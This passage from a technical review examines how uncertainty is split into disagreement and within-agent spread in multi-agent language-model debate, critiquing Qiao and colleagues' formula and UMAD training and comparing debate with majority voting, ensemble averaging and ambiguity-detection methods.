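Nobody can observe $\varphi$ in a large model. Qiao and colleagues therefore consider only whether the agent's answer is right or wrong. Their lemma takes logarithms of the odds rule from the first section, which turns its multiplication into an addition:

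$$\log(\text{odds after reading})=\log(\text{odds before})+\log(\text{factor from the messages}).$$

The last term is positive when the messages favour the right answer. A positive term makes a correction more likely, and a negative term makes a corruption more likely.

In this form the effects of successive messages add up, but only if the agent weighs each message in light of the earlier ones. Suppose an agent is right with probability 0.2, so its odds are 1 to 4. A message that is twice as probable if the agent is right as if it is wrong raises the odds to 1 to 2, and a second, independent message of the same strength raises them to 1 to 1. If the second message only repeats the first, the odds should stay at 1 to 2, and an agent that treats the repetition as new evidence will raise them too far.

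### From sampled answers to two numbers

The experiments used seven models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama families. Two agents, running either the same model or different ones, debated for five rounds on problems from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. In each round, the measurement went as follows:

1. Give each agent the question and the messages so far, and sample several responses.
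2. Extract the final answers and merge equivalent ones, such as 1/2 and 0.5.
3. Turn each agent's counts into probabilities. An answer that only the other agent gave gets a probability of zero.
4. Average the two distributions. The entropy of this average is the total uncertainty.
5. Average the two agents' own entropies to get the within-agent spread, and subtract it from the total to get the disagreement.

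Suppose two agents each give five responses. Agent A answers 3/8 four times and 64/343 once, while agent B answers 3/8 once, 64/343 three times and 3/4 once. Their entropies are 0.72 and 1.37 bits, which average 1.05. The panel's average distribution is 50% for 3/8, 40% for 64/343 and 10% for 3/4, with an entropy of 1.36 bits. The disagreement is the difference between 1.36 and 1.05, or 0.31 bits.

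The paper reports 5 responses per prompt in its main text and 16 in its appendix. This discrepancy affects how far we can trust small differences, because the upward bias in measured disagreement is about three times as large with 5 responses as with 16. With 16 responses from each of two agents, an engineer would have to generate 32 responses before the debate begins, and could take a majority vote among those instead of running the debate.

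Within-agent spread also depends on the sampling temperature. Qiao and colleagues set it to 1.0 for these measurements, but they list 0.6 as the inference temperature for their trained agents. A higher temperature usually makes a model's answers to the same problem more varied, and the formula counts the extra variety as aleatoric.

The paper describes the sampling after the first round in two ways that can give very different results. In one description, the agents hold 16 separate debates on the same problem, and the researchers pool the answers from all 16. In the other, the agents hold a single debate, and the researchers sample each agent 16 times in every round, then pick one response from each to continue.

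Suppose both agents always end a debate certain of the same answer, but that answer depends on how the debate happened to start. In half of the 16 debates they settle on 3/8, and in the other half on 64/343. Pooling the debates gives each agent an even split between the two answers, so the within-agent spread is 1 bit. Within a single debate the spread is zero, because both agents are certain once they have read its messages. A high aleatoric term could therefore mean that agents are unstable or that separate debates reach different but firm conclusions.

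Pooling can also hide disagreement. If agent A answers 3/8 and agent B answers 64/343 in half of the debates, and they swap answers in the other half, they disagree in every debate, but their pooled distributions are identical, so the formula gives a disagreement of zero.

### Copies have no disagreement to lose

Two copies with the same prompt start with zero true disagreement, as in the treasure chest example. Disagreement can't be negative, so any measured fall from the first round of a homogeneous debate must come from sampling error.

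Such a fall can easily occur even if the two copies had the same answer distribution all along. With 16 responses from each copy, chance differences between the two sets of answers create an apparent disagreement of about 0.02 bits if two answers are equally likely, and about 0.09 bits if five are. If the researchers then pair up the responses and start a separate debate from each pair, and the two agents in every pair come to agree, the two sets of answers become identical and the measured disagreement falls to exactly zero.

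The prompt that Qiao and colleagues used makes it doubtful that copies of a model ever truly disagreed. Each agent sees both solutions from the previous round, its own and its peer's, without being told which is which. It must work out which is right and summarise it, or write a new solution if both are wrong. If the agents see nothing else, two copies receive identical prompts in every round, so their true disagreement stays at zero.

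The paper's notation allows each agent to have its own context. If agents can also see their earlier replies, copies of the same model can begin to differ after the first exchange, but the difference would come from what they had read. Disagreement in an ordinary ensemble must come from the models because all members receive the same input, but this is no longer guaranteed after the first round of a debate.

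Two different models can truly disagree from the start, and Qiao and colleagues found that such pairs typically began with more disagreement than two copies of the same model. The disagreement between copies roughly indicates how much chance alone would produce, so only the excess over that amount is meaningful.

### Disagreement fell in failed debates too

Qiao and colleagues sorted the debates into successful, neutral and failed ones by how accuracy changed. Disagreement declined in all three groups, and they concluded that debate tends to produce consensus whether or not the consensus is right. Accuracy did not always rise when disagreement fell, which suggests that disagreement is not simply removable error.

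Within-agent spread was more informative. It stayed low or fell in successful debates and stayed high or grew in failed ones, which often involved weaker models such as those in the Llama family. Qiao and colleagues describe neutral debates as ones in which the benefit of exchanging information and the harm from instability cancel out. *The Value of Variance*, also presented at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reports that uncertainty measured within agents, between agents and in the panel's output reliably indicates failed debates.

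Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A mathematics problem normally has one right answer, so an agent that nearly always gets it right must nearly always give the same answer. If there are four possible wrong answers and an agent is right 90% of the time, the entropy of its answers can't exceed 0.67 bits. If it is right half the time, the entropy can be as high as 2 bits. A debate that makes agents highly accurate on a problem will therefore leave little spread in each agent's answers, whatever caused the improvement. An agent with little spread can still be inaccurate, because it may give the same wrong answer every time.

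Model strength may explain some of the rest. Weak models are more likely to lose track of a long prompt and to accept a bad argument, so their answers could become both more varied and less accurate without either change causing the other. Testing whether the spread of answers decides the outcome would require changing the spread without changing the agents' ability. Researchers would also need to try predicting failures from the spread in early rounds to see whether it gives a useful warning.

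When agents who begin at 0.9 and 0.1 both move to 0.5, their disagreement falls by 0.53 bits and their average within-agent spread rises by the same amount. In Qiao and colleagues' terms, the debate has achieved an epistemic gain at an equal aleatoric cost. But the rise in spread needn't be a sign of confusion, since two people who hear a strong case against their own view might reasonably become undecided in the same way.

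The researchers also measured the share of answers that switched between right and wrong after the first exchange. Stronger models switched less often, and pairs of different models switched at a rate between those of the two corresponding same-model pairs. This rate counts both corrections (wrong to right) and corruptions (right to wrong), so it doesn't show whether the switching helped. If 20 of 100 answers switch, accuracy stays the same with 10 corrections and 10 corruptions, but rises by 10 percentage points with 15 corrections and 5 corruptions.

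### One failed debate and one successful one

The paper includes an example of each outcome. In the failed debate, two copies of a model had to find the fraction of a cone's volume filled by the largest sphere that fits inside it. The cone has a height of 4 and a base radius of 3, so its slanted side is 5 long. By similar triangles, the sphere's radius $r$ satisfies $r/(4-r)=3/5$, so $r=3/2$ and the sphere fills 3/8 of the cone.

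One agent got this problem right. The other used 3/4 where it needed 3/5, then dropped a factor of 3 when calculating the volume, and answered 64/343. After the debate, both agents answered 64/343. Qiao and colleagues attribute the first agent's switch to conformity.

In the successful debate, two different models looked for the greatest integer less than $(\sqrt7+\sqrt5)^6$. One expanded the expression correctly to $6768+1144\sqrt{35}$, replaced $\sqrt{35}$ with 5.916 and arrived at 13,537. The other added $(\sqrt7-\sqrt5)^6$, which is between 0 and 1, to the original expression. The square roots cancel in the sum, leaving exactly 13,536, so the answer is 13,535. After reading this, the first model changed its answer to 13,535.

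The first agent's approximation of 5.916 was accurate enough, since the expression then comes to 13,535.904, which gives the right answer. The agent's mistake was an error in the multiplication or addition, not the trap of approximation that Qiao and colleagues describe. Its peer also missed this error and criticised the use of an approximation without a calculator. Neither agent found the actual mistake, but the debate still corrected the answer, which is possible because an agent can switch to a better solution without working out what was wrong with its own.

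### Why a different model might offer more

The paper's theorem about heterogeneous panels defines the *epistemic gain* of a message $m$ as the mutual information between the message and the reader's hidden belief, $I(\varphi;m\mid x,c)$. It relies on an assumption that messages from copies soon become redundant. Once an agent has read one message from a copy, a message from a different model is assumed to carry at least as much further information as another message from a copy:

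$$I(\varphi;m_{\text{different}}\mid x,c,m_{\text{copy}})\;\ge\; I(\varphi;m'_{\text{copy}}\mid x,c,m_{\text{copy}}).$$

Qiao and colleagues conclude that a different model offers at least as much epistemic gain as a copy. For two messages, the information in the pair is the information in the first plus whatever the second adds. Adding $I(\varphi;m_{\text{copy}}\mid x,c)$ to both sides of the assumption therefore shows that a copy and a different model together provide at least as much information as two copies.

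The assumption already contains almost all of the conclusion. It may well be true of many pairs of models, but it needs evidence. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and a message that repeats a shared mistake adds little. The assumption also doesn't settle whose *first* message is more useful. Suppose a copy always supplies one helpful fact and a different model supplies nothing relevant. After the agent has read the helpful fact, neither a second copy nor the different model adds anything, so the assumption holds even though the copy was the better peer. In a panel of two, each agent has only one peer, so an engineer would care about which peer's first message is more useful.

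Epistemic gain also differs from accuracy, because its definition uses the agent's belief, $\varphi$, and doesn't include the right answer. A peer whose messages strongly influence that belief has a high epistemic gain even if the messages are usually wrong. In their summary for general readers, Qiao and colleagues say that epistemic uncertainty reflects "useful disagreement and potential information gain". The formula measures disagreement, but whether the disagreement is useful depends on which agent is right and which one changes its answer.

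In the experiments, a small model benefited more from some peers than from others. In an earlier version of the paper, an untrained Qwen model with 3 billion parameters debated either a copy of itself or a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Its average score over five sets of problems rose from 35.9% to 38.1% with the copy, and from 36.8% to 45.1% with the newer model. But the newer model scored 45.1% before the debate, so the larger gain could come from having a peer that was better at mathematics rather than one that was different. Pairing different but equally accurate models would separate these explanations.

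### Training agents to debate

Qiao and colleagues concluded that prompts alone may not control these changes in uncertainty, so they trained the agents with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes several responses to a question, a program scores them, and the model is adjusted to make the better responses more likely. A response normally earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The adjustment depends on how far each response's reward is above or below the average for its group. Their method, UMAD, changes this procedure in two ways.

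The first change gives more weight to the model's more confident responses. For each response, the program calculates how improbable the tokens were under the model, on average, and compares the result with the rest of the group. If $u$ is the number of standard deviations by which the response is less confident than average, its weight is $e^{-0.25u}$. The weight is 1.28 for a response one standard deviation more confident than average and 0.78 for a response one standard deviation less confident. Training therefore rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones more strongly when they are confident. This change is meant to reduce the aleatoric cost.

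The second change rewards an agent for helping its peer. If the peer is right in 40% of its responses before reading the agent's solution and in 80% afterwards, the agent earns an extra 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.1. This reward is meant to increase the epistemic gain.

The main test paired the 3-billion-parameter model with the stronger 4-billion-parameter one. The models trained on 7,500 MATH problems in two-round debates, then debated for five rounds on new problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to AIME, a difficult American competition. The table gives the weaker model's average accuracy over the five test sets, with round 1 showing the answers it wrote alone.

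| Training | Round 1 | Round 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 54.8% | 16.0 |
| Each model trained alone | 38.3% | 60.2% | 21.9 |
| Trained in debates, reward for right answers only | 36.1% | 60.2% | 24.1 |
| Trained in debates with both changes (UMAD) | 37.6% | 66.5% | 28.9 |

None of the training methods made the weaker agent better at solving these problems alone. After UMAD training, it scored slightly lower in round 1 than the untrained model. The entire improvement appeared once the agent could read its partner's solutions, so the training seems to have taught it to use them better.

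By round 5 the weaker agent had caught up with its partner, which scored 65.8%. The difference of 0.7 points is about what one more correct AIME answer adds to the average, because each AIME set has only 30 problems but counts for a fifth of that average. There is little sign that the pair reached answers its stronger member could not have reached alone.

When the two models that had trained alone debated each other, the weaker one reached 60.2% and the stronger one 67.8%. Both agents in the UMAD pair ended below 67.8%, but their average was higher, at about 66% against 64%. The higher average is an advantage if every agent's answer matters. An engineer who needs only one answer, and knows which model is stronger, would have done slightly better by training the two models separately and using the stronger one's final answer.

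On the 2025 AIME problems, the weaker of the separately trained models was right 1.1% of the time alone and 28.9% of the time after five rounds of debate. Its partner had started at 33.3%. The weaker model may have learned to recognise a good solution, which is often easier than producing one, or to trust its partner, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures. It probably didn't find the solutions independently after a hint, because it could solve almost none of the problems alone.

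The stronger of the separately trained models also improved, from 59.3% to 67.8%, although its partner was right much less often. Its partner's poor solutions might still have contained useful ideas, but the model also had four more chances to check its own work. Having it recheck its work without a peer would show how much of the gain depended on debate. The researchers limited responses to 2,048 tokens, so later rounds may also have let the agents finish solutions that had been cut off, but they found that much longer limits raised accuracy only slightly.

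Training helped much less when both agents were copies of the 3-billion-parameter model. In the earlier version of the paper, the copies averaged 38.1% and 38.3% after five rounds without training, and 39.4% and 40.1% with UMAD. Qiao and colleagues attribute the limited gain to a lack of new information when the agents are the same model. The copies also had no stronger partner to catch up with, which would explain the result equally well.

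### What the rewards measured

UMAD's training used neither term of the formula, so its success doesn't confirm that the two terms describe the benefits and drawbacks of debate. The confidence weight depends on the probabilities of tokens, while the aleatoric term depends on how final answers vary. A model can word the same answer in many ways, or write a fluent and confident solution that ends in a different answer each time. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities don't always match uncertainty about meaning.

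The other reward depends on whether the peer's answers become more accurate, so calculating it requires an answer key, unlike the disagreement term. If this reward works, it shows that agents can be trained to help their peers reach right answers. But an engineer who has only unlabelled questions can't use it to find out which disagreements are worth discussing.

Each change on its own also made the weaker agent worse than ordinary debate training did. It reached 53.5% with only the reward for helping its peer and 55.9% with only the confidence weight, compared with 60.2% with neither. If the effects added up, using both would have given about 49%, but it gave 66.5%. The two changes may depend on each other, perhaps because an agent has to write steadily before its peer can learn from it. Or results may vary a great deal from one training run to the next. The reported margins of error can't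 rule this out because they cover repeated tests of the trained models, not repeated training.

After UMAD training, within-agent spread fell over the rounds for both agents, while the weaker one became more accurate. That fits the researchers' account, but it would also happen if the weaker agent had learned to adopt a more reliable partner's answers. In untrained copies of the small Qwen model, token confidence fell as accuracy rose, so token confidence is not a reliable guide to accuracy. The confidence weight compares responses only within a group, so it doesn't directly penalise this fall in confidence.

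## Is the spread within one agent irreducible?

Qiao and colleagues ran their debates on mathematics problems and classed the spread of each agent's own answers as aleatoric. But a mathematics problem has no aleatoric uncertainty in the classical sense. The product of 17 and 24 is always 408, so if an agent answers 408 on some attempts and 398 on others, the randomness is in how the agent calculates. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) likewise gives "What is 2+3?" as an example of epistemic uncertainty, since a model that knew how to add would have no doubt about the answer.

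Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define the two parts by comparing an agent with the truth instead of with other agents. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of answers and $p$ the agent's. Then

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log_2 p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log_2\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

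If a question has one right answer, $p^*$ gives that answer a probability of 1, so the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is $-\log_2$ of the agent's probability of being right. For an agent that is right 60% of the time, this is 0.74 bits. Suppose two copies of this agent form a panel, and whenever either one is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. The panel formula gives 0 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.97 bits of aleatoric, although nothing about the question is random. The spread that the formula labels "aleatoric" may therefore still be reducible.

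### Outvoting the errors

An engineer can reduce the errors that come from this spread without any debate. Suppose every agent is right with probability 0.6 on a question with two possible answers. The agents are identical, so their disagreement is zero. If the engineer collects 15 independent responses, the majority is right whenever at least eight of them are, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{15-k}\approx 0.79.$$

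If each response is right with probability 0.4 instead, voting has the opposite effect.

| Responses in the vote | Majority right, if each response is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each response is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The agents learn nothing in either case, and a single response still has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Only the outcome of the vote becomes more predictable. With 15 responses, the entropy of the vote is 0.75 bits in both columns, but accuracy has risen by 19 percentage points in one and fallen by 19 in the other.

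The improvement in the middle column is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) states the theorem's assumptions: there are two options, the voters choose independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Separate responses to the same prompt are independent because the software draws each one afresh. This is compatible with Kohli's finding that nine judges gave only about as much information as two independent votes, because Kohli measured errors across many questions, some of which were hard for every judge. On a single question, a majority vote can still fail if the shared answer distribution favours a wrong answer.

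With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose an agent gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. With enough responses, the right answer will almost certainly get the most votes. If a second agent is also right 40% of the time but gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, the wrong answer will almost certainly win. The first agent's answers have an entropy of 2.52 bits and the second's have 0.97, so voting helps the agent with far more "aleatoric" uncertainty and hurts the one with less.

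In one set of results in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), the model was right more than half the time on 20% of the problems, but the right answer was its most common answer on 45%.

### When a wrong answer leads

In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), voting among nine solutions per problem chose a wrong answer on 28.4% of problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. On most of these problems, none of the nine solutions was right. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of all problems.

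It is hard to tell in advance which questions these are. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single responses with majority votes among 64 responses and found that, for small models, voting lowered expected accuracy on most of the hard science problems. Neither agreement among a few responses nor token entropy reliably identified the problems where voting would help.

Voting can correct fewer errors when models reason before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 responses. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, which makes errors harder to outvote. Problems where the variety of answers could affect the result were also 2.7 times rarer with reasoning on.

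Even when a model's most likely answer is wrong, a copy of the same model may be able to correct it. In *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, Feng, Htut and colleagues (2025) found that a model may give a confident wrong answer when asked a question directly, yet answer correctly when a different question requires the same fact. For example, a model might name Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia, but Canberra when asked where the Australian parliament meets.

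Feng and colleagues made panels of five agents from one model, either Claude 3 Sonnet or Llama 3 70B. Each agent answered a different question that required the same fact, and the agents then compared answers in pairs. The researchers selected the questions on which all five agents ended with the right answer, and took this as a sign that the model had contained the needed fact all along. Before the agents interacted, an average of 19% of their answers to these questions were wrong. The rate ranged from 11% for questions about well-known subjects to 33% on TruthfulQA for Llama.

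They also examined 45 of these cases by hand. In 42% the new question was worded very differently from the original, in 22% a wrong answer was more popular in that context, and in 20% the added context was closely associated with a different answer.

The 19% doesn't show how many of a model's errors the procedure can fix, because the researchers selected questions that ended well. Across all the questions, the procedure completely corrected 18% of Claude's wrong cases and 27% of Llama's, but 2.5% of Claude's right cases and 8.9% of Llama's became partly wrong. On 50 questions that the model definitely couldn't answer, the agents settled on "I don't know" for 54%, failed to agree on 36%, and agreed on a wrong answer for 10%. So agreement on an answer was a fairly good sign of knowledge, at least in these 2024 models.

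Changing a question's wording can help where repeated sampling doesn't. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time when asked directly and 70% of the time with each of four other wordings. Repeating the direct question and taking a vote will almost always give the wrong answer. If each of the five wordings supplies an equal share of the responses, 58% will be right on average, so a large vote will probably give the right answer.

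The wording also changes the split. Five copies given the direct question don't disagree, but five copies given the different wordings disagree by 0.18 bits. The formula would class that disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, although the model's knowledge is unchanged.

### What averaging gains without discussion

Disagreement also has a use that doesn't depend on the agents exchanging messages. Krogh and Vedelsby showed this in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995), with an equation now called the ambiguity decomposition. ("Ambiguity" was their word for disagreement among networks and has nothing to do with unclear questions.)

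Let $p_i$ be agent $i$'s prediction, $\bar p$ the panel's average prediction and $y$ the true value. Each agent's error is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth, so

$$(p_i-y)^2=(p_i-\bar p)^2+2(p_i-\bar p)(\bar p-y)+(\bar p-y)^2.$$

Now average over the agents. The middle term disappears because the distances from the average cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives

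$$\underbrace{(\bar p-y)^2}_{\text{error of the average}}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i(p_i-y)^2}_{\text{average error of the agents}}-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

In the panel whose agents give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with $y=1$, the agents' squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41. Their average prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. The gain from averaging the predictions is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, exactly the variance between the agents.

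Qiao and colleagues treat the between-agent variance as removable by debate, but it is also the amount of squared error that simple averaging removes. If a debate moves both agents to 0.5, each has a squared error of 0.25, which is no better than the error of their average before the debate. To do better than averaging, a debate has to move the average towards the truth.

Krogh and Vedelsby pointed out that a million identical networks contain no more information than one. They also warned that low disagreement doesn't imply low error. The earlier panel, whose agents were both at 0.1, is an example.

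Their remark about identical networks is consistent with the voting example, in which combining identical agents did help, because their networks always gave the same output for the same input, while a language model's responses vary. We can apply the same equation to single responses by counting a right response as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The disagreement between the responses is then the spread within the agent.

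| Squared error | Each response right 60% of the time | Each response right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One response, on average | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average of very many responses | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Majority of very many responses | 0 | 1 |

Averaging lowers the error by 0.24 in both columns, which is the variance within the agent (0.6 × 0.4). Under squared error, then, averaging removes exactly the term labeled aleatoric in the panel formula. Voting doesn't guarantee this reduction because it turns an average of 0.4 into certainty about the wrong answer.

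In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) explain that the ambiguity decomposition, in this form, applies only to squared error and an ordinary average, so it can't explain why all ensembles work, though researchers often cite it for that. They derive similar equations for several other penalties, each with its own way of combining predictions. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, as in a majority vote, the effect of disagreement depends on what the right answers are.

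Averaging suits forecasting because the desired output is a probability. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, combined forecasts from five models on 113 yes-or-no questions about events in 2025, without discussion between the models. Their score gives 0 points for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. They tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts per question among the models. The best combination used two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

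Grok 4 was only the third-best forecaster on its own, but leaving it out made the team 1.7 points worse, more than leaving out any other member. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made the team less than 0.1 points worse because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. The researchers used the same questions to choose the best team and to score it, and they reported no margins of error, so the exact figures may not hold for new questions. Still, the ranking fits the theory, since a model that disagreed with the others helped the team more than its own accuracy would suggest.

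### Questions that only the user can settle

Some questions have more than one good answer because the user has left something out. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" The answer is the New York Yankees if the user means a team, and Yogi Berra if the user means a player.

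Suppose one agent interprets the question as being about teams, another interprets it as being about players, and each gives all its probability to one answer. Their disagreement is 1 bit and the spread within each agent is zero, so the panel formula classes all the uncertainty as epistemic. A debate might lead both agents to answer "the Yankees", which would remove the disagreement without establishing what the user meant. If each agent switched between the two answers at random, the formula would class the same uncertainty as aleatoric. The agents could identify both meanings and answer each one, but not in a debate that ends in a vote on a single answer.

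Hou and colleagues designed a method to detect missing details. A language model first writes several clarifications of the question, such as "'This country' refers to the US" for "Who is the president of this country?" The model under test then answers each clarified version several times. If $C$ is the clarification, the entropy of the combined answers splits as follows:

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{I(Y;C)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{E_C\big[H(p(\cdot\mid C))\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

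This is the panel formula with its labels swapped. Disagreement between the clarified versions counts as aleatoric because it comes from the question, and the spread within each version counts as epistemic because it remains after the question is clear. Hou and colleagues caution that the epistemic label assumes no other source of aleatoric uncertainty. The right labels depend on what differs between the members.

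They tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people had marked the ambiguous questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the disagreement between clarified versions scored 0.72 at picking out the ambiguous questions. The ordinary aleatoric term, computed by varying the worked examples in the prompt, scored 0.54 and had the same average value for clear and ambiguous questions. The method scored 0.90 with the dataset's own clarifications, so the hardest step was working out the possible meanings of a question.

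Hou and colleagues also proposed showing the clarifications to the user as options. This should help when the question is unclear but not when the model lacks knowledge. Consistent with this, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that clarification lowered one Llama model's uncertainty from 1.87 to 1.18 on questions classed as ambiguous, and that it helped least on questions where the model lacked knowledge.

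Walha and colleagues kept the swapped labels but allowed answers to be partly similar. Their method, Spectral Uncertainty, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the similarity of each pair. It scales the table of similarities so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and computes their entropy as if they were probabilities. For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Unrelated answers ($s=0$) have an entropy of 1 bit, identical ones ($s=1$) have 0, and close ones ($s=0.8$) have 0.47 bits. Ordinary entropy would count the close answers as either identical or entirely different.

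In their tests, GPT-4o wrote up to ten clarifications per question, and the model under test answered each one ten times. The table shows how well the aleatoric term detected ambiguity, on the same scale as before. Hou and colleagues made AmbigInst, a set of deliberately ambiguous instructions.

| Dataset and model | Method of Hou and colleagues | Spectral Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Phi-4 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
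| AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AmbigInst, Phi-4 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| AmbigInst, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Spectral Uncertainty worked well on the instructions, but on AmbigQA it was not much better than chance for Llama 4 Maverick, even with up to 100 responses per question. AmbigQA's questions are often ambiguous in subtle ways. Hou and colleagues got better results with the dataset's own clarifications, which suggests that GPT-4o may have missed some of the ambiguities.

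### Questions with several right answers

Clarification doesn't always leave a single answer. Tomov and colleagues note that the question of which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack has one answer, insulin, while the question of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes has several reasonable answers. They call the uncertainty about medication irreducible, although a doctor could narrow the choice by asking about the patient. A request to name one princess in the film *Frozen* is a clearer case, because "Elsa" and "Anna" are both right and no detail is missing.

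They proved that disagreement is a useful warning of error when there is only one right answer. Disagreement can't exceed the entropy of the panel's average distribution, so when disagreement is high, the average can't give any answer a high probability, including the right one. For example, on a question with two possible answers, a disagreement of 0.53 bits means that the panel's average probability of the right answer is at most 88%. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee low error, but the two usually occur together if the models are accurate on average.

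The proof fails when several answers are right. Tomov and colleagues estimate that the true distribution for the *Frozen* question is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. If one agent always says "Elsa" and the other always says "Anna", their disagreement is 1 bit, the maximum for a pair. Yet their average is 50–50, which is only 0.09 bits from the truth by the definition above. Any prediction matches one possible truth perfectly and is far from another, so no calculation based on the prediction alone can distinguish the two cases.

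To test this, they estimated true answer distributions for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's subject. They then measured how often an estimate of epistemic uncertainty was higher for whichever of two questions had the larger true error, where 50% is chance. The estimates included the disagreement between a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model, the entropy of a single model's answers grouped by meaning, and the iterative prompting method of Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues.

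| Estimate | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA (several) | AmbigQA (one or several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between three models | 85–87% | 50–51% | 58–60% |
| Entropy of one model's answers | 73–91% | 52–59% | 57–67% |
| Iterative prompting | 69–90% | 53–60% | 56–66% |

All three estimates worked well on questions with one right answer and were close to chance on MAQA. Even iterative prompting, which was designed for questions with several good answers, did poorly. On the most ambiguous questions, many estimates tended to be lower when the true error was higher.

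These results depend on treating Wikipedia's frequencies as the truth. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong about the princess, but by this definition its error is infinite because it never says "Anna". Tomov and colleagues found similar frequencies in other collections of text, but that doesn't show that a good model should reproduce them. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that disagreement doesn't measure distance from a distribution than that it doesn't predict unacceptable answers.

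*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested how well uncertainty measures predict whether an answer is wrong, which is closer to what an engineer needs. Adding information about whether the question was ambiguous improved the predictions for every model and uncertainty measure in the study. However, the method needs training questions already labelled as clear or ambiguous.

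## Does exchanging messages remove more error than voting?

A majority vote removes many errors because an agent's separate answers often go wrong in different ways. A debate starts from the same separate answers and adds rounds of reading and rewriting. These rounds are worth adding only if they remove errors that a vote would have left. Choi and colleagues argue that these rounds usually don't. They prove that, in a simple model of debate, exchanging answers does not change an agent's expected belief in the right answer. In their experiments, voting also scored higher on average than every form of debate they tried.

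### Belief as a set of counts

In the model, an agent's belief is a list of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent first draws a set of answer probabilities at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose shape depends on the counts, and then draws an answer using those probabilities. When averaged over the first draw, the chance of each answer is its share of the counts. An agent with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one is right with probability 3/5.

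After each round, the agent adds one count for every answer it has read, including its own. Suppose its counts total $S$, its belief in the right answer is $p$, and it reads $n$ answers. If the agents it reads have an average belief of $p$ as well, it should expect $np$ of those answers to be right. Its expected new belief is then

$$\frac{Sp+np}{S+n}=p.$$

So the belief is a martingale. The condition on the average holds for copies of one model that all read one another, because they start with the same counts and add the same answers.

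For example, let three copies each start with counts of 3 and 2. One round can go in four ways.

| Right answers among the three | Chance of this | Each agent's new belief in the right answer | Chance that a new majority vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 | 32% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 | 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 | 68% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 | 84% |

The new beliefs, weighted by their chances, still average 0.6. But the theorem applies only to single agents, not to the vote. A majority vote is right 64.8% of the time on the first answers and 64.2% of the time after one exchange. The vote gets slightly worse because all three agents have updated on the same lucky or unlucky set of answers, so their next answers tend to be right or wrong together.

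These copies never disagree in the sense of the panel formula, so a reader of Qiao and colleagues would also expect the debate to achieve nothing. Choi and colleagues extend the theorem to panels whose agents hold different beliefs. If all agents have the same total count and all read one another, the panel's average belief is a martingale. If the two agents who start at 0.9 and 0.1 have ten counts each, split 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, both add the same answers in every round, so the gap between their counts stays at 8 while the totals grow.

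| Rounds of debate | Expected beliefs in the right answer | Variance between agents | Expected average chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.111 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.5 |
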